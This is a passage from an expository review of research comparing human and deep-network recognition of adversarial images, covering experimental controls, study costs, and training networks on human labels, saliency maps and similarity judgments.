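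Wichmann and Geirhos agree with part of the criticism. They warn that ranking models by one score can turn science into "a spectator sport" and discourage new ideas that do badly at first. But they reply that a model can be good in one respect and poor in another. Predicting behaviour and explaining it are separate aims, and deep networks are the best predictors of object recognition so far even though they explain little. They also find it informative when a network fails to predict people's errors, because this suggests that it processes images differently from people.

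This reply is convincing about failures, because a model that cannot predict people's answers is not an adequate model of them, whatever features it uses. But it does not answer the complaint that the score doesn't show what to fix. Rajalingham and colleagues' data support both sides. The data were dense enough to reject every network tested, but the object's size, position, angle and contrast together explained only about 10% of the mismatch.

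In ordinary photographs, shape and texture usually point to the same object, so a network that relies on texture can predict the answers of people who rely on shape. Adversarial images are less prone to this problem because an attack can separate shape from texture, and the network's predictions then fail. But an attack also changes thousands of pixel values at once, in a pattern nobody specified, so a wrong answer does not reveal which part of the pattern caused it. Elsayed and colleagues could say more about causes because they also showed each perturbation upside down, and Veerabadran and colleagues could because they asked about both cats and trucks using the same pair of pictures. Testing more attacked images without such controls would measure the mismatch more precisely but would not clarify its cause.

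## How could the data be gathered and used?

New experiments will explain more if they include controls from the start. Borji's study kit, which anyone can reuse, already has several. It contains a set of images and a web page that shows them one at a time and records each answer and how long it took. It keeps the matched random noise and the "Cannot tell" button from the pilot. No participant sees the same photograph at two strengths, because someone who has just seen a clear picture of a horse might recognise the degraded version by its colours. Clean pictures appear among the others as attention checks.

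The pass mark for those checks has to be below 100%, since people named only 85% of the clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Borji set it at 55%, and all five participants passed. A larger study should use one set of clean pictures to check attention and another to measure normal accuracy. Otherwise, removing people who misread the clean pictures would raise the measured accuracy on them.

The kit's noise control can end up weaker than the attack, especially in very dark or very bright photographs. The kit scales the noise to the size of the attack and adds it to the photograph, but then clips any value outside the allowed range, which shrinks the change. Rescaling the noise after clipping would fix this.

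The "Cannot tell" button also has a drawback, because a participant who presses it gives no label to compare with a model's. A follow-up question could ask that person for the most likely class. The first answer would show whether the person accepts any label, and the second would show whether they still have partial knowledge.

Other kinds of adversarial image need different controls. For small perturbations, researchers can mirror the perturbation or turn it upside down. Fooling images and controversial stimuli don't alter an original photograph, so researchers can't match noise to the size of the change and must compare labels instead. If people choose "bagel" for many images in a set, then choosing it for the golden blob is weak evidence that they see a bagel there.

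Reznik and colleagues used further checks that would suit any online study: answers given in under a second, errors on five easy pictures, more than five identical responses in a row, and contradictory answers to 30 repeated images. They settled the rules in a pilot, then excluded four of 64 people. Repeating images also reveals how often people contradict themselves, which limits how well any model can predict their answers. The researchers have released their images, code and anonymised responses, so a shared collection could start with their 10,080 judgments.

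### Setting the strengths

Difficulty does not rise evenly with the strength of a change. In Borji's pilot, people's accuracy was about the same at distances of 0 and 2.5, then fell from 88% to 9% between 2.5 and 12. A larger study could first run a pilot to find the strengths at which people score about 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, plus one at which they are guessing. Xu and colleagues built their difficulty scale for distortions on the same principle. With 100 pilot judgments at each strength, the standard error of each accuracy estimate would be at most five percentage points.

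Choosing strengths by human difficulty would not work for every kind of image. Small perturbations barely affect people's accuracy when there is no time limit, so strengths chosen this way would be far above the pixel budgets that break networks. The pixel budget is a better scale for perturbations. Model metamers could vary by the network stage they match, and fooling images and controversial stimuli by the models' confidence. Researchers could then compare people and models within each family, but a "medium" fooling image would not be comparable to a "medium" perturbation because the two scales measure different things.

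### New images for new models

A fixed collection of images becomes a weaker test as models change. Reznik and colleagues found that models do worst on images aimed at them, so a new model tested only on old images has an advantage. Researchers can remove this advantage by working in rounds. They generate controversial stimuli using the new model alongside the others, collect people's answers, revise the models that predicted those answers badly, and generate new images against the revised models.

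Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte reviewed the use of controversial stimuli in *Making models disagree to learn how brains compute*, published in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in August 2026. The Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), a short summary of the review, connects the method to Bayesian optimal experimental design, which chooses the experiment likely to be most informative. Golan and colleagues had earlier proposed choosing images by how much they should reduce uncertainty about which model is correct:

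expected information = H(M) − E[ H(M | answer) ]

H(M) is the uncertainty about which model is correct, measured in bits. It is 1 when two models are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The second term is the average uncertainty that remains after a person answers. If one model predicts that 90% of people will call an image a lion and the other predicts 10%, one answer provides about 0.53 bits on average. If the predictions are 90% and 60%, one answer provides about 0.09 bits, so the experiment would need roughly six times as many answers to learn the same amount.

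The calculation assumes that one of the models is correct. Kriegeskorte says in *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, a Zuckerman Institute interview about the review, that usually all the current models are wrong, though some are less wrong than others. If one model labels an image a 3, another labels it a 7 and people see no digit, the image does little to separate the models but shows that both are wrong. Participants therefore need a way to reject both labels, and researchers should keep such images even if they score low on expected information.

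Controversial stimuli also cannot reveal an error that every model shares, because the search selects only images on which models disagree. For example, they would not include an image that every model labels a bagel but no person does. This is a good reason to keep the other families of adversarial image in the collection.

Researchers have tried repeated rounds with people on problems other than images. *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem* (2026) used tasks built from hidden Markov models, random processes whose underlying state an observer cannot see directly. In each round, a program picked tasks on which the current model of human behaviour predicted that people would do much worse than an ideal learner. Participants attempted the tasks, and the researchers refitted the model to the results.

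People fell well short of the ideal learner, but always by less than the model had predicted. A search for images that people will misread would probably overestimate their errors in the same way, because it would exploit errors in the model that stands in for them. The new tasks also became similar to earlier ones within a few rounds. This repetition keeps an experiment small but could miss many other kinds of error, so some images in each round should come from outside the search.

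### What a first collection would cost

No published study has proposed the following design, which only illustrates the scale of the work. It covers six families: small perturbations, fooling images, label-keeping large perturbations, controversial stimuli, larger changes made with robust models, and model metamers. Each has five strengths with 400 images at each strength, and ten people judge every image:

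6 × 5 × 400 × 10 = 120,000 trials

Reznik and colleagues collected 168 usable judgments in a session of about 20 minutes and paid $12 an hour, or about $4 a session. At those rates, 120,000 trials would take 715 sessions and cost $2,860 in participant pay, before the recruitment platform's fees. If the study excluded four in 64 participants, as Reznik and colleagues did, and still paid them, the total would be about $3,050.

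A much larger collection of judgments on ordinary photographs already exists. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgments of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10, or about 51 for each. They paid 2,571 people $1.50 each for about 15 minutes, or roughly $3,900 in total. That is $6 an hour, half of what Reznik and colleagues paid, but even at the higher rate the total would have been about $7,700.

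The basic design leaves out several things that a good study would need. The table applies the same rates to some of them.

| Design | Trials | Participant pay |
|---|---|---|
| Basic design | 120,000 | $2,860 |
| Basic design, but each trial takes twice as long | 120,000 | $5,716 |
| Basic design with 100 judgments per image | 1,200,000 | $28,572 |
| Added noise controls for the three families that start from a photograph and alter it | 60,000 | $1,432 |
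| Added controversial stimuli for one new model | 6,720 | $160 |

The second row matters because Reznik and colleagues offered only two labels, and choosing among sixteen would probably take longer. The third row shows what it would cost to learn how people's answers split on individual images. A cheaper option, at nearly twice the basic cost, would be to collect 100 judgments for each of a tenth of the images and ten for each of the rest.

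How researchers assign images to participants matters as much as how many judgments they collect. If each person saw 168 images drawn at random from the 12,000, two people would share only two or three on average, too few to calculate their error consistency. Researchers could instead divide the images into 72 sets and show each set to the same ten people. Every pair in a group would then share about 168 images, and the study would need only 720 sessions. Each set should mix families and strengths without repeating a photograph.

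The budget for paying online participants also does not cover controlled displays. Repeating some of the tests with faint perturbations and brief exposures in a laboratory would require staff time and equipment, which could easily cost more than the participants' pay.

The last row of the table is for a study that pairs one new model with each of four old ones and follows the procedure of Reznik and colleagues. Such a study would produce 672 images, and collecting ten judgments of each would take 40 sessions. The computing would be a greater burden, because eight searches for each combination of models and categories would make 1,792 searches. With up to 11,000 pictures in each search, the new model might have to classify almost 20 million pictures.

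This is feasible for a network on a laboratory's own computers, but it could be very expensive for a commercial model if the company charges for each picture. The search also requires the model's scores or probabilities, which the company may not provide. These obstacles may be a bigger reason than participant pay for the lack of human comparisons with the leading multimodal models.

### Training on people's uncertainty

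Human answers can train a model as well as test one. Peterson and colleagues replaced each photograph's single correct label with the share of people who chose each label. They trained eight kinds of convolutional network to minimise this loss:

loss = −Σ p_people(c | x) · log p_model(c | x)

The sum runs over the ten classes c, and x is the picture. Suppose 60% of people call a blurry picture a cat and 40% call it a dog. A network that gives "cat" 99% and "dog" 1% has a loss of about 1.85, while one that gives 60% and 40% has a loss of about 0.67. With the usual single label "cat", the first network would have the lower loss, 0.01 against 0.51. Training on people's answers therefore penalises the network for certainty that people do not share.

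The networks trained on 9,000 of the labelled photographs at a time. Human labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10's other 50,000 photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less familiar pictures, such as gazelles counted as deer and zebras counted as horses. These gains are small, but the networks also became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Their second choices improved by about 5% on average.

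Peterson and colleagues tested whether any softened labels would produce the same benefits by comparing human labels with other ways of spreading probability over several classes, including a method that blends two pictures and their labels. The networks trained on people's answers to individual pictures were better at predicting human uncertainty about new pictures. Single labels drawn at random from those answers worked about as well as the full shares of answers for each class, so the benefit came from what people had answered rather than from the format of the labels.

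Peterson and colleagues also report that these networks resisted adversarial attacks significantly better. That result needs confirmation with a strong attack such as AutoAttack, because training a network to be less certain changes the gradients that an attack follows. An attack may then fail because the gradients guide it poorly, even though some small change to the image would still fool the network.

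None of the 511,400 judgments were of attacked images, so they could affect how a model classifies such images only indirectly. A more direct method would use people's answers as labels in adversarial training. If an attack makes a horse look like a dog to most people, the network would learn "dog" instead of "horse". This would address the errors that Bartoldson and colleagues found in benchmark labels.

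Asking people to judge every image during such training is impractical. Training a network for 100 passes over 50,000 photographs, with each photograph attacked again on every pass, produces five million different images. One judgment of each would cost about $119,000 at the rates above. Training would also have to wait for the answers, and training another network would produce different images. Researchers would have to train a second model to predict people's answers and use its predictions instead. The classifier could learn the second model's mistakes, so people would still need to judge samples of the images during training.

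### Training on the parts people use

A label does not show why somebody chose it. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks with human data on which parts of a picture matter and how people use them. More accurate networks tended to match people less well. The researchers' training method, the neural harmonizer, improved both the match and the networks' accuracy.

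*Adversarial Alignment* applied the method to 14 networks and then attacked them. The human data came from the online game ClickMe, which had produced maps of the parts that players considered important in nearly 200,000 ImageNet pictures. The training loss combines three parts:

loss = λ₁ · Σᵢ ‖ [z(Pᵢ(g))]⁺ − [z(Pᵢ(φ))]⁺ ‖ + classification loss + λ₂ · Σ θ²

Here g is a map of the pixels that most affect the network's answer, and φ is the human map of the same picture. Pᵢ blurs and shrinks both maps to one of several sizes, z puts them on a common scale, and the plus sign removes negative values. The first part is small if the network and the players emphasise the same regions. The last part penalises large network weights θ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the extra parts count.

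The researchers used a three-step version of PGD and searched for the smallest change that altered the network's answer. They limited the total size of the change rather than the change to each pixel value. They ran the attack on 1,000 pictures and 283 networks, including the 14 harmonized ones. They then measured the size of the successful change and how closely its location matched the human map.

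Among ordinary networks, the more accurate ones tended to need larger image changes to fool them (a correlation of 0.70), but those changes were less concentrated on the parts of the image people use (−0.53). Harmonized networks also needed large changes, and the changes that fooled them matched the human maps better than those for any other network. These changes often distorted a monkey's face while leaving the background alone.

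The average change needed to fool a harmonized ResNet-50 was 14.69 in the paper's units, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The first figure is only about 61% of the second, though the paper describes it as approaching the adversarially trained network's. The harmonized network was 14% more accurate on clean pictures, so the method is a different compromise between accuracy and resistance rather than a replacement for adversarial training.

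The match between attacks and human maps is also less surprising because harmonizing trains the network's gradient to point to the regions that players marked, and that gradient determines which pixels the attack changes. The attack should therefore target those regions even if the network's categories remain unlike people's. A three-step attack may also miss smaller changes that would fool the network. The paper reports a similar pattern with a stronger attack, but only in a very small experiment.

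More importantly, no participant classified the attacked pictures. The paper argues that an attack on a monkey's face will affect people as it affects the network. But people can recognise a monkey with a slightly distorted face, so changing the face may not mislead them. To test this directly, ten people could judge each of the 1,000 pictures attacked through one harmonized network, which would cost about $240 at the same rates. The same people should also judge pictures attacked through an ordinary network, with changes of the same size.

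### Training on similarity judgments

Similarity judgments capture relations that a list of labels leaves out. In a common version, people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. If a participant removes picture k, that person has treated i and j as the most similar pair. A model can predict this choice from the similarity s between its own internal descriptions of the pictures:

p(i and j stay together) = exp(s_ij) / [ exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk) ]

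If the three similarities are 3, 1 and 1, the model gives the first pair a probability of about 79%. Training raises the probability of the pairs that people keep together.

Muttenthaler and colleagues developed this approach further in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025). They trained a teacher model to imitate human similarity judgments, then used it to adjust large pretrained vision models. This allows training on far more pictures than people could judge. The adjusted models predicted human similarity judgments better and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

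Coping with unfamiliar pictures is different from resisting an attacker who searches for the model's weaknesses. The teacher is also a network, so its judgments of an attacked picture might be nothing like a person's. Researchers could still use similarity judgments to collect better data on adversarial images. Participants could see an altered picture of a dog beside ordinary pictures of a dog and a crab, and choose which two belong together. They would not have to name a picture that resembles nothing, although they would still be making a forced choice.

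### Would the gains survive a new attack?

A model can learn the human answers in a fixed collection without learning why people gave them. If every image labelled "Cannot tell" contains colourful noise from one attack, a model could learn to reject that noise and still accept an unreadable image from another attack. The network that Zimmerli and colleagues trained on coloured masks lost part of its improvement when the colours changed. Borji's detector caught every label-keeping attack on ResNet-18, but none after the attack was adapted to evade it.

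Testing on new images from the same attack would not expose this problem, so researchers could train on five of the six families and test on the sixth, leaving out each family in turn. They should also attack the finished model and ask people about the resulting images, because a new attack can change what people see. A model that matched people on old images but reached only 50%, the chance level, on new two-choice images would have learned patterns specific to the collection rather than how people judge images.

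If each round of training uses new answers, the images in that round can no longer serve as an independent test of the model. A public test set could also end up in a model's training data by accident, because companies train on very large collections from the internet. Researchers would therefore need to keep some images and answers private, preferably including a whole family of attacks.

Repeated rounds could show progress if people agreed with the model more on each round's newly targeted images, approaching their level of agreement with one another. A failed search for adversarial images would be weaker evidence, because the search might be poor or focused on a few familiar kinds of error. The best evidence would be that the model keeps matching people when independent researchers design the attack.

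### Should a classifier copy human errors?

A model of human vision and a safe classifier need different training targets. The model of human vision should predict the answers people give, including their mistakes. The classifier should give the correct answer if the picture contains enough evidence, and otherwise decline. The two targets are the same for many adversarial images, but not all.

| People's response | A model of human vision should | A safe classifier should |
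|---|---|---|
| They recognise the object with time to look | Recognise it | Recognise it |
| They misread it at a glance but not with more time | Predict both answers, according to viewing time | Give the correct answer |
| They agree that an altered horse shows a dog | Answer "dog" | Answer "dog" or warn that the picture may have been altered |
| They cannot tell what it shows | Predict uncertainty or guessing | Usually decline to answer |
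| They lean very slightly towards "cat" when comparing two pictures of an omelette | Predict the slight bias | Answer "omelette" |

The fourth row depends on what makes an answer correct. Traffic lights exist for people to read, so a classifier that reports "green" when nobody could see a light is suspect. In a medical scan, a network might detect real signs of disease that doctors miss, and a later laboratory test could confirm them. Forcing that network to match the doctors' uncertainty would discard useful evidence. But the network's confidence alone does not show that the evidence is real, since Borji's attack also produced confident, correct labels.

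Label shares alone also cannot distinguish shared uncertainty from disagreement among confident people. If 60% of participants are certain that a picture shows a cat and 40% are certain that it shows a dog, the shares are the same as if everyone had been unsure and guessed in those proportions. A model of human vision should distinguish the two cases, and the designer of a safety system would want to know which one applies. Researchers could tell them apart by asking participants to rate their confidence or to label the same picture more than once.

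Reznik and colleagues recommend evaluating robustness separately from agreement with people. A developer could use human answers to find images where a classifier's behaviour needs explaining, without training it to repeat every human mistake. Some systems may need both an accurate classifier and a model of human errors. Peterson and colleagues suggest that predicting human errors could help a driverless car anticipate nearby drivers. If glare makes a red light look green to people, the car's classifier should still report red when its cameras can see it, while a separate model of human vision predicts that another driver may enter the junction.
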